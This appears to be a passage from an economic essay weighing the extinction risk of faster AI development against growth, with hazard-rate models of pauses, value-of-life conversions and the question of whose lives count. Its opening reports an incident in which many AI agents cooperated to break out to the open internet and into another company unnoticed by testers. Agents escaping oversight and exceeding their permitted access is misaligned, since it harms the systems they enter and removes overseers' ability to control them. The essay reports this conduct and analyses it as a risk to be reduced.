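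Since July, forecasters have had some direct evidence about how AI agents behave. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to reach the open internet, and the researchers running the test did not know that the agents had broken into another company, according to the Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents.

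The incidents show that current agents will sometimes break into systems, cooperate to do so and go unnoticed for a while. They don't show that the agents wanted to harm people or could have resisted for long once the company tried to stop them. Getting from a break-in to extinction would take both, and a more capable model might or might not have that intent and ability.

How much the incidents should change an estimate depends on how surprising they were. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance that AI will end in catastrophe, or odds of one to nine. If such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the odds become two to nine and the estimate rises to 18%. If developers were bound to have such accidents in either world, the estimate should stay at 10%.

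Several prominent researchers have given high estimates since then. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said that the risk from present models is low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). These people know the technology well, but reporters seek out those who are worried, so their views are not a representative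 sample of the field.

OpenAI's testing procedures had gaps. Engineers can fix such gaps if they have time, which supports a slower pace. However, they found these gaps by running capable agents, so they would have learned less if a delay had stopped them from studying such agents.

### Hazard rates

A single figure for total risk doesn't show when the danger arises, and timing is what a slowdown changes. A hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per month, given that it hasn't happened yet. Adding up the rates over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is:

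**Probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)**

Here e is about 2.718. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is 11.3%, which is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

The formula can also be used to convert a risk into a cumulative hazard. A 10% risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.105, and a 75% risk to 1.386. Halving the hazard lowers the 10% risk to about 5% and the 75% risk to 50%. The 75% risk falls by a smaller proportion but by far more percentage points, 25 compared with about five.

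### State hazard and step hazard

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways danger can build up. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world. Each extra month is another chance for the model to escape control or for a criminal to misuse it. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take. A slowdown therefore adds months of state hazard, and it reduces step hazard only if people use the time to make AI safer.

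Suppose developers take 18 months to reach transformative AI, the state hazard is 0.005 a month and the advances carry a total step hazard of 0.10. The cumulative hazard is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, which gives a 17% risk of extinction. If they take 30 months and learn nothing in the extra year, the cumulative hazard is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 and the risk is 22%, five percentage points higher.

Suppose they instead spend the extra year on safety research before going through the same 18 months. Waiting adds as much as 0.06 to the total hazard, in which case the research has to remove about a third of the remaining 0.19 to make up for it. If the models in use during that year are much safer, with a hazard of 0.001 a month, waiting adds only 0.012 and the research has to remove just 6%. The best time to wait is therefore while existing models are still fairly harmless, provided researchers can learn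 things from them that will apply to later models.

### How long waiting pays

People face other dangers while they wait. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause human extinction, and a safe superintelligence might be able to prevent it. Binder (2021), whose work Gan builds on, compares this background hazard with the progress of safety research. If the aim is only that humanity survives, it pays to keep waiting as long as:

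**Yearly fall in AI risk ÷ chance that AI goes well > background hazard per year**

Suppose the AI risk is 20%, research removes a tenth of what remains each year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. In the first year, research raises the chance that AI goes well from 80% to 82%. That is a relative gain of 2.5%, far more than the 0.1% background hazard, so waiting is worthwhile. The yearly gain shrinks as the risk falls, and waiting remains worthwhile until the AI risk reaches about 1%, which takes nearly 30 years at this rate of research.

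A government that fears for its country may stop waiting much sooner. If it sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war that AI could prevent, then by the same formula it should build AI once the extinction risk has dropped to about 9%, after seven or eight years. The rest of humanity would prefer it to keep waiting. The formula leaves out people who would die of disease or old age during the wait, whom Bostrom includes when he calculates the best delay.

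There are few direct estimates of how fast the risk falls. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a 50% risk and guesses that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. At that rate, researchers would need about 50 years to solve the problem. The guess also assumes steady progress, but the number of researchers and the quality of the models they study have both changed a great deal since 2022.

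### Whether faster growth could shorten the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for speed on the basis of state hazard. Suppose humanity is in a dangerous stage, with technology powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet enough wealth or ability to protect itself well. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar of consumption less relative to staying alive, so they spend more on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Faster growth gets them through the stage sooner. If the stage lasts 100 years at a hazard of 0.001 a year, the total risk is 9.5%. If growth is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%.

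In this argument, speed doesn't reduce the step hazard, the risk that comes with each advance, because humanity makes the same advances either way. Any reduction in risk from moving faster also depends on protection keeping up with technology. Wealth can pay for better protection over decades, but a legislature would have little time to react to an AI takeoff that lasted 18 months.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which nobody reduces the risk from transformative AI and growth increases the hazard. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Doubling the growth rate then doubles both the hazard in any given year and the cumulative hazard over any fixed number of years. But the economy reaches each level of consumption in half the time, so the cumulative hazard up to that level is halved. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore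 about whether the danger ends at some level of technology. If it does, getting there quickly can save lives, but if the danger keeps growing with the economy, faster growth only brings it forward.

### A model of the trade-off

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines hazard rates with the decisions of an AI laboratory. In his main scenario, the laboratory uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to research more capable models and 5% to research safety. Its computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the state hazard and step hazard of all later models by the same proportion.

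He assumes the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff and 75% risk. At full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 at the end, and three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, so a developer that halted only when its models looked alarming could easily halt too late.

Gan infers how well safety research works from another of the project's judgments, that the risk would drop to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. He treats this as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual share. To end at 40%, the year of research has to reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which is a 40% risk. Each month of ordinary safety research must then remove 8.3% of every later hazard. This is the rate that would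 make the project's two guesses consistent, and Gan did not observe any research achieving it.

He then asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the hazard and a deadline. The cap is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The deadline is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake after that. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it almost six times. With all its computing power on safety, the laboratory needs 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. It has at most 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

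Gan proposes that the laboratory first spend 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, without advancing the frontier. It then follows the normal 18-month path to stronger models, reaching each advance exactly a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled during the pause, this path takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, which leaves 87.5% for safety research.

Under this policy, the laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose everything they would have gained in the first two years. They lose only 13% of the value over five years, because the services become much more valuable as models improve and computing power grows. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the laboratory could meet the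 cap by learning for only 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1%.

Much of the reduction in risk comes from how the laboratory uses the year. A year's delay cuts the risk from 75% to 40% if safety research keeps its usual share during the pause. The risk falls to 15% if the laboratory moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety during the pause. It falls to 8% if safety also gets nearly all the computing power during later development, even though Gan assumes research is less productive in that case. An advocate of caution who cites the 8% should therefore be ready to defend a near-total shift of resources as well as a delay.

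The inputs are judgments, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan writes that his numbers show what the AI Futures Project's example implies and are not estimates. He assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules, that its computing power keeps growing during the pause, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. The results depend heavily on how much safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. If half of it becomes useless as capability rises, learning first makes sense only if research is more productive than the scenario assumes.

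### What a year's pause would remove

Gan's method also works for people who think the total risk is lower. The table below scales his hazard to different levels of total risk but keeps its pattern over time. It shows the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual share and no change in development afterwards. In the "As assumed" column, a month of research removes 8.3% of later hazard. In the other columns, research is half as productive, a tenth as productive, or useless.

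| Risk without a pause | Research as productive as assumed | Half as productive | One-tenth as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | −35 points | −18 points | −2.9 points | +0.7 points |
| 10% | −6.2 points | −3.8 points | −0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 1% | −0.63 points | −0.39 points | −0.08 points | +0.02 points |

Two people who both put the total risk at 10% can therefore disagree by a factor of eight about the value of a year's pause, only because one expects safety research to be more productive. Someone who puts the total at 10% and accepts the assumed productivity expects the pause to remove 6.2 percentage points of risk. Someone who puts the total at 75% but thinks research is only a tenth as productive expects it to remove 2.9 points, less than half as much.

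The 2022 guess of one percentage point a year and the invented figure of 0.8 points from the expert panel are both close to the value in the one-tenth column of the middle row. This agreement is weak evidence, because the first figure is an author's guess and the second depends on an assumption about how far apart two scenarios are. It still suggests that a reader without strong views should consider effects of around one percentage point as well as the much larger ones in the first column.

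The figures measure the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who thinks half of such losses would end in extinction should halve the figures to get the effect on extinction risk, and then consider separately the harm to people who survive under machines they can't control.

### Ways a slowdown could increase the risk

The last column of the table describes a pause that achieves nothing, which could happen if companies spent it selling more of their existing models. One of the AI Futures Project's options is a pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers. Gan assumes that a laboratory doing this would still learn at half the usual rate by watching its models in use. Such a pause reduces the risk if it comes early, but from about month 15 of the takeoff it does more harm than good, because the models in use are already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge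 could make safer.

Another worry is that progress could surge when a pause ends, because companies would have more chips than before and could use them all at once. In Gan's scenario, the risk is 20% if the pause begins in the second month and the laboratory then returns to its full research effort. It is 15% if the pause begins immediately and the laboratory then only repeats the normal path. Part of the difference comes from the later start, but the rest supports this worry. A regulator could prevent a surge by limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research after the pause, although it would need a way to check how the laboratory was using its chips.

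Critics of an early pause also point out that researchers can learn more from stronger models. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. Pausing at the beginning is still best, because the early knowledge makes the rest of the takeoff safer. Waiting until month nine is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless later, and then it lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%. However, Gan starts with AI that can already automate software engineering, so the result doesn't contradict Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have been too early.

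Gan's model leaves out the possibility that a more careless rival could take the lead. In the earlier race example, this cancelled two of the five points of safety that the leader gained by slowing down. The reductions in the table therefore assume that the rival doesn't overtake or that it slows down too. A rival at least gives the leader a reason to use its time well, since a short pause with most of the computing power devoted to safety can reduce the risk more than a longer pause in which safety research stays small.

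Faster development brings warning incidents sooner, which some people prefer because they hope such incidents will make the world act in time. But it also leaves less time between a warning and the arrival of models that could do far worse. After the July incidents, companies took weeks to investigate and change their procedures, and governments have been slower. If three-quarters of the danger does fall in the last three months of a takeoff, a warning at the start of those months would probably come too late for governments to pass a new law.

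## Convert economic losses and risk of death into one unit

Economists measure a debt crisis in lost dollars, while the main danger from faster AI is a higher chance that everyone dies. To compare them, we have to express both in the same unit. Governments already do this for smaller dangers, such as road accidents and air pollution, by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death.

### The value of a statistical life

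Suppose a safer road junction would lower the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, and each would pay $100 for it. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. The value of a statistical life, the sum a society will spend to prevent one expected death, is then $10 million. This is not the price of a particular person's life, which hardly anyone would give up for $10 million. Economists infer the value from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work.

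The Stanford economist Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US agencies routinely value a life at $10 million or more. The average American consumed about $56,000 worth of goods and services in 2023, so $10 million is about 180 years of average consumption. The figure is higher than a lifetime's consumption because people value being alive for much more than the money they spend.

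The value of a statistical life in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has risen with prices and incomes, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. At $13.2 million, a life is worth about 236 years of consumption. A higher value gives any given risk of death more weight against economic losses.

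### A debt crisis as a risk of death

Suppose a debt crisis lowers an American's consumption by 10% for ten years. The total loss is one year's consumption, or $56,000. Dividing that by $10 million gives 0.56%, or about 1 in 180. By this exchange rate, living through the crisis is as bad as facing a one-off 0.56% risk of death.

| Loss of consumption | Total, in years of consumption | Equivalent risk of death at $10 million a life | Equivalent risk of death at $13.2 million a life |
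|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for one year | 0.01 | 0.0056% | 0.0042% |
| 1% for ten years | 0.1 | 0.056% | 0.042% |
| 10% for ten years | 1 | 0.56% | 0.42% |
| 25% for ten years | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The last row is about as large as the income that Greeks lost after 2010.

These figures apply if the crisis is certain without faster AI and impossible with it. If faster AI lowers the chance of the 10% crisis by only one percentage point, the benefit is a hundredth as large, equivalent to a 0.0056% risk of death. An American who cared only about this benefit and their own survival should accept the extra speed only if it added less than 0.0056 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

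A crisis can also kill people, and those deaths need no conversion. A decade after defaulting, countries had life expectancies 1.1 years lower than similar countries. If an American crisis permanently shortened lives by that much, someone with 40 years left would lose 2.75% of their remaining life, which is about five times as bad as the lost consumption. Most of those countries were much poorer than the United States, so the American loss would probably be smaller. Still, a debt crisis's effect on health is a stronger argument for taking risks with AI than its effect on income.

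### When growth is worth a risk of extinction

We can also use the exchange rate to work out how much danger people should accept in return for the growth AI might bring. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% each year people run it, but also has a small chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years to run it and, if they survive, keep the level of consumption they have reached forever. The model treats all the growth and risk as happening at once, so it ignores the wait for the benefits.

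Running the AI for one more year has a cost and a benefit:

1. The cost is the yearly risk of extinction multiplied by the value of being alive.
2. The benefit is the yearly growth rate multiplied by the value of consumption.
3. Both apply to the same people over the same future, so the number of people and the discount rate cancel out.
4. Dividing both by the value of a year's consumption leaves a simple rule.

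**Keep running the AI while: growth per year ÷ extinction risk per year > value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption**

Jones estimates the right-hand side by dividing $10 million by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left. This makes a year of life worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 he takes as annual consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the left-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, which is more than six, so people should run it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the left-hand side is five, so they should not start. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

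At a 1% risk, people should eventually stop developing AI, because as they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them and another 10% of consumption does less for them. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

### Diminishing returns to consumption

How long that takes depends on how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when risk aversion is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3. A risk aversion of 1 is called log utility because well-being then rises with the logarithm of consumption.

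Under log utility, the value of a year of life rises by one year's consumption each time consumption multiplies by about 2.7. Raising that value from six years' consumption to ten therefore takes four such multiplications, or a 55-fold increase in consumption. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, during which the cumulative risk of extinction reaches 33%. When risk aversion is 2, the value of a year of life rises almost in proportion to consumption, so it reaches ten years' consumption after consumption has grown by 57%.

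| Risk aversion | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

All three rows assume a 1% yearly risk. At 2%, people should accept no risk at all, whatever their risk aversion.

A modest change in the value of life relative to consumption can reverse that last result. If we use the 2023 consumption figure of $56,000 instead of $40,000, a year of life is worth only 4.5 years' consumption. People with log utility should then run the AI for about five years even at a 2% yearly risk, accepting a 10% chance of extinction. If we also use the Transportation Department's value of $13.2 million per life, a year of life is worth 5.9 years' consumption, and they should again refuse to run it.

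Behavioral studies usually find risk aversion above 1, often around 1.5, but the people who decide may not be typical. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones notes that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. He also expects poorer countries to accept more risk, because they gain more from higher incomes. By his formula, when risk aversion is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

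But the formula fails for the very poor. With the same risk aversion, it implies that a person who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the American average, would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less and would disagree. Numbers that fit Americans therefore can't simply be applied to the whole world.

Diminishing returns also make a crisis worse when its losses are spread unequally. If risk aversion is 2 and everyone's consumption falls by 10%, the harm is about a tenth larger than the simple conversion gives. If a quarter of people instead lose 40% each and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is the same, but the harm is about two-thirds larger than that figure from the simple conversion. The ten-year crisis would then be equivalent to a risk of death of about 0.9% instead of 0.56%. A country could avoid much of that extra harm by supporting people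 who lose their jobs.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Jones's second model more closely resembles a single decision to build transformative AI. Society either keeps growing at 2% or builds an AI that raises growth to 10% but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. He assumes that people have a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes and value each later year 1% less than the one before.

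If risk aversion is 2 and a year at today's consumption scores 6, no year can score above 7, however rich people become. Over the whole future, after allowing for impatience and ordinary deaths, life without AI scores 325, and life with AI scores about 342 if AI does not cause extinction. People should therefore refuse AI if its risk of extinction is above 4.9%.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
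|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 2 or 3, infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because it can only raise the score from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway. As Jones said in a 2025 talk, "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV or a 3rd iphone." When risk aversion is 1 or less, well-being has no upper limit, and people should accept almost any risk for infinite wealth. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt the 35% figure too.

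These results weaken the argument for speed that making everyone extremely rich would justify a large risk of extinction. For people who already live comfortably, most of the extra consumption adds little to their well-being, so even a small risk of extinction can outweigh the benefit.

### Why longer lives count for more than money

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction much more than extra income does. An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that such an AI cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risk of extinction then rises from 4.9% to 29% when risk aversion is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when it is 3.

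A lower death rate gives people more years, while extra consumption makes each year slightly better. Without discounting future years, someone who expects to live 100 more years could accept up to a 50% chance of dying now to raise that to 200. With Jones's discount rate, the years ahead count as 50 at today's death rate and 67 at the lower one. A 25% chance of dying now would reduce the 67 to about 50, so the acceptable risk is about 25% before counting any gain in consumption. Most of the 29% therefore comes from longer lives.

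This is the best economic argument for taking risks with AI, but it depends on a very large medical advance. If AI instead lowered the death rate by a tenth, the highest acceptable risk in the same model would be about 10%. The argument also works only if the medical advance requires the more dangerous systems. If existing or specialised models could cure the same diseases, people could live longer without taking that risk.

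Jones's figures compare building AI with never building it, and getting it a year sooner is worth far less. In his second model, with a risk aversion of 2, the extra growth from having AI a year earlier justifies at most about 0.2 percentage points of added extinction risk. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit is about 0.6 points, mainly because 0.5% of people would otherwise die during that year. Someone who would accept a 29% risk of extinction to have AI at all should therefore reject a plan that brought it forward by a year and added one percentage point of risk.

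Jones also leaves out the possibility that AI could be made safer during a delay. He acknowledges that it may be best to wait until research can no longer lower the risk, and only then apply calculations like his. So even if his calculations find a high risk acceptable, that is no reason to take it today if another year of research would reduce it at little economic cost.

His results become stranger when he lowers the discount rate, which makes the future count for more. Births in his model continue at the same rate when people live longer, so the population grows faster, and total well-being includes everyone who is born. If the discount rate is low enough and AI brings infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk exceeds 90% with the longer lives but is about 3% or less without them, when risk aversion is 2 or more. The 29% doesn't depend on these extra people, because a model with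 no births and a 1% discount rate also gives 29%.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by the pseudonymous harsimony (2024), supposes that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If twice as many people count as twice as good, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 52%. If each additional person adds less value than the last, it is 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly that value falls. The calculations are informal, but they suggest that people who rely on the larger numbers should first decide how much new lives matter.

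### A much lower limit on acceptable risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, that people value each year 3% less than the one before, and that risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, society should build AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% if risk aversion is 1 (log utility) and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2.

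The 0.28% limit differs from Jones's figures mainly because it rests on a different value for a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a bare minimum at which life has no value. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would make a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. At American living standards, that is $24 million a year, or nearly $1 billion for someone with 40 years left. Replacing this value with Jones's six years' consumption, and leaving everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

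People don't behave as if a life were worth $1 billion, so the 0.28% figure is a poor guide to the risks they would accept for themselves. A government might still choose a limit that low because it considers extinction much worse than many separate deaths, but it should state that moral judgement openly instead of building it into the rate used to convert deaths into lost consumption.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much of its consumption society would give up to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even under log utility, which makes people much more willing to gamble than a risk aversion of 1.5 does, society would give up 87.5% every year, forever. The calculation assumes an economy growing by 30% a year, so even after this sacrifice, consumption would return to its starting level within about seven years. With Jones's value of life, society would still give up about 80%.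 The result is therefore much less sensitive to the value of life than their limit on acceptable risk is, though it depends on extraordinary growth.

### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

Society can spend some of its income on making AI safer, though much of the debate assumes it has to choose between growth and safety. In his 2025 paper, Jones takes it as given that someone will build AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP, largely because people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount to give up.

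The value of a statistical life suggests a larger effort could be worthwhile. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of GDP a year. But spending that much is justified only if it removes the whole 1% risk.

In his baseline, Jones assumes that spending is less effective at reducing risk. He assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or a quarter of a percentage point. He finds that the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

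He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and Jones considers the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

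The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the exchange rate, though. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000 in today's money, but the third of a percentage point of risk it removes is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula seems to count ten years of spending when it calculates the fall in risk, but only one year when it calculates the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simulations have the same problem, so their large percentages should carry little weight.

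The case for spending much more is still good if safety research works better than the baseline assumes. Spending $310 billion a year for ten years would cost each American about $9,000. That is worthwhile if it lowers their risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points, which is roughly a tenth of the risk if the risk is 1%. In Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so research would achieve this in little more than a month. Jones instead assumes that spending a year's entire GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Neither assumption comes from measurements of safety research, so better evidence on what research achieves would be more useful than a more precise value of life.

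### From small risks to large ones

The exchange rate between money and risk of death is based on people's choices about small risks, but the risk from AI may be large. A person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death might not pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk, because most people don't have that much. They might also refuse to accept a 10% risk in return for $1 million, because they might die before enjoying it.

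Jones's formula for well-being gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The next table assumes that risk aversion is 2, that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and that any change in consumption is permanent. The simple exchange rate, six times the risk, lies between what people would pay to avoid a risk and the compensation they would need to accept it.

| Immediate risk of death | Simple exchange rate | Most they would pay to avoid it | Least they would need to accept it |
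|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% of consumption | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 38% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 47% | No amount is enough |

The simple rate works well up to about 1%, so extending it from road accidents to AI may be tolerable for a choice that changes extinction risk by a percentage point or less, as a one-year delay might. For a decision to accept a 10% total risk, the rate greatly understates how much people would need to gain. The table relies on a formula that economists fitted to small risks, so it can't prove that real people would respond this way to large ones.

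People may also value their lives differently when someone else chooses the risk. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay agrees to the risk and receives the money, but most people have not agreed to the risk from AI, and some might get little of the extra income. The value of a statistical life does not include any objection they have to being put at risk without their consent or to getting little in return.

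### One person's risk and everyone's risk

A purely selfish person would be indifferent between a 10% risk that everyone dies and a disaster certain to kill a randomly chosen tenth of humanity, because both give that person a 10% chance of dying. With eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is also the same, at 800 million. Jones treats the two as equally bad in his models, though he notes that many people would not.

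Survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, but extinction would leave no survivors. Growiec and Prettner point to research suggesting that evolution favours greater caution about risks that everyone shares than about equal risks that people face separately, because a population can replace some of its members but can't recover if it loses them all.

Counting extinction as worse than the sum of its deaths lowers the acceptable risk. If it is twice as bad, the 4.9% limit in Jones's growth model falls to about 2.4%, and if it is ten times as bad, to about 0.5%. The right multiple depends largely on how much future people count. We can't derive it from the value of a statistical life, which measures only what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death.

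## Decide whose lives and which future people count

A government that compares a national loss with extinction has to decide whether to count only its own citizens, everyone alive, or future generations as well. Counting more people increases the estimated loss from extinction but leaves the estimated loss within one country about the same. This lowers the break-even risk, which is the change in extinction risk at which the gains and losses from developing AI faster cancel out.

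The debt crisis described earlier, a 10% fall in Americans' consumption for ten years, can serve as the national loss. Making it one percentage point less likely is worth as much to each American as avoiding a 0.0056% risk of death. Across 340 million Americans, that is worth about 19,000 lives. Dividing 19,000 by the number of people who count gives the break-even risk.

### Citizens only

If only Americans count, the break-even risk is the same 0.0056 percentage points, or about 1 in 18,000. Even a government that gave no weight to foreigners or future generations should reject the faster course if it added more risk than that and had no other benefits.

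Shulman and Thornley (2024) similarly argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind governments use for road safety, already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. The case for this spending therefore doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the very distant future. At $10 million a life, lowering extinction risk by 0.01 of a percentage point is worth $1,000 to each American, or $340 billion in total.

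Shulman and Thornley think one prominent longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would also justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today. A democratic government can't base its policy on that. But it could also spend whatever its citizens would willingly pay to help others. If each American would give $50 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend another $17 billion a year, which is useful but far less than a longtermist would ask for.

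A longtermist can answer that governments may use both arguments. Many people who never think about the distant future would still find it especially terrible for one generation to end humanity. But the dispute affects only safety measures too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley's argument alone justifies a cheap measure that removes even a small part of the risk.

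### Everyone alive

Americans are about 4% of humanity, so extinction would kill roughly 25 times as many people as the citizens-only calculation includes. If everyone counts equally and the crisis stays inside the United States, the break-even risk falls to 19,000 ÷ 8 billion, or 0.00024 percentage points. If the crisis did as much total harm abroad as at home, the break-even risk would be twice as high.

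Economists often assign a lower value of a statistical life to poorer countries, because people there can pay less to avoid danger. If the value rises in proportion to income, Americans account for about a quarter of the total value of lives worldwide, since they produce about a quarter of the world's output. The break-even risk is then 0.0014 points, only four times lower than when counting citizens alone.

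That method is reasonable for deciding how much a poor country should spend on its own roads, but it works badly here. Suppose an American who earns $80,000 and a Kenyan who earns $8,000 would each give up a tenth of a year's income to avoid the same risk. The American would pay $8,000 and the Kenyan $800. Counting the Kenyan's life as a tenth of the American's on that basis assumes a dollar is worth the same to both of them, although the Kenyan needs it far more. It would be fairer to count their lives equally.

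A government still has special duties to its own people, who pay its taxes and elect it. Few voters object when it builds hospitals at home instead of abroad. But exposing foreigners to danger is different from declining to help them. Most people would think it wrong for a country to save money by dumping poison into a river that flows across its border, even if its own citizens gained more than the foreigners lost. A risk of extinction from American AI is more like the poison than the hospitals, because foreigners did not choose it and 96% of humanity can't vote in American elections.

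Defenders of speed can reply that foreigners would also share in AI's benefits, and that a rival may be exposing Americans to the same kind of danger. The United States should count the benefits to foreigners. A threat from a rival may justify some risk to bystanders, but the United States would still have to count that risk.

If a government compromises by giving each foreigner's life a tenth of the weight of a citizen's, the break-even risk is 0.0017 points. That is about a third of the citizens-only figure, because foreigners far outnumber citizens.

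Ignoring foreign deaths can also harm a country's own citizens. For example, 24 countries the size of the United States might each face a decision that gains them the equivalent of 19,000 lives but adds 0.005 percentage points to extinction risk. Each country expects its own decision to kill 17,000 of its citizens, so each goes ahead. Together they add 0.12 percentage points, so each should expect to lose about 400,000 people. All of them would be better off under an agreement that made each country count the others' deaths.

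### Future generations

If future people count as much as those alive now, extinction becomes far worse and delay matters much less. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom cites his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" for this conclusion. Even a very long delay in technology can in theory be the best choice if it lowers existential risk.

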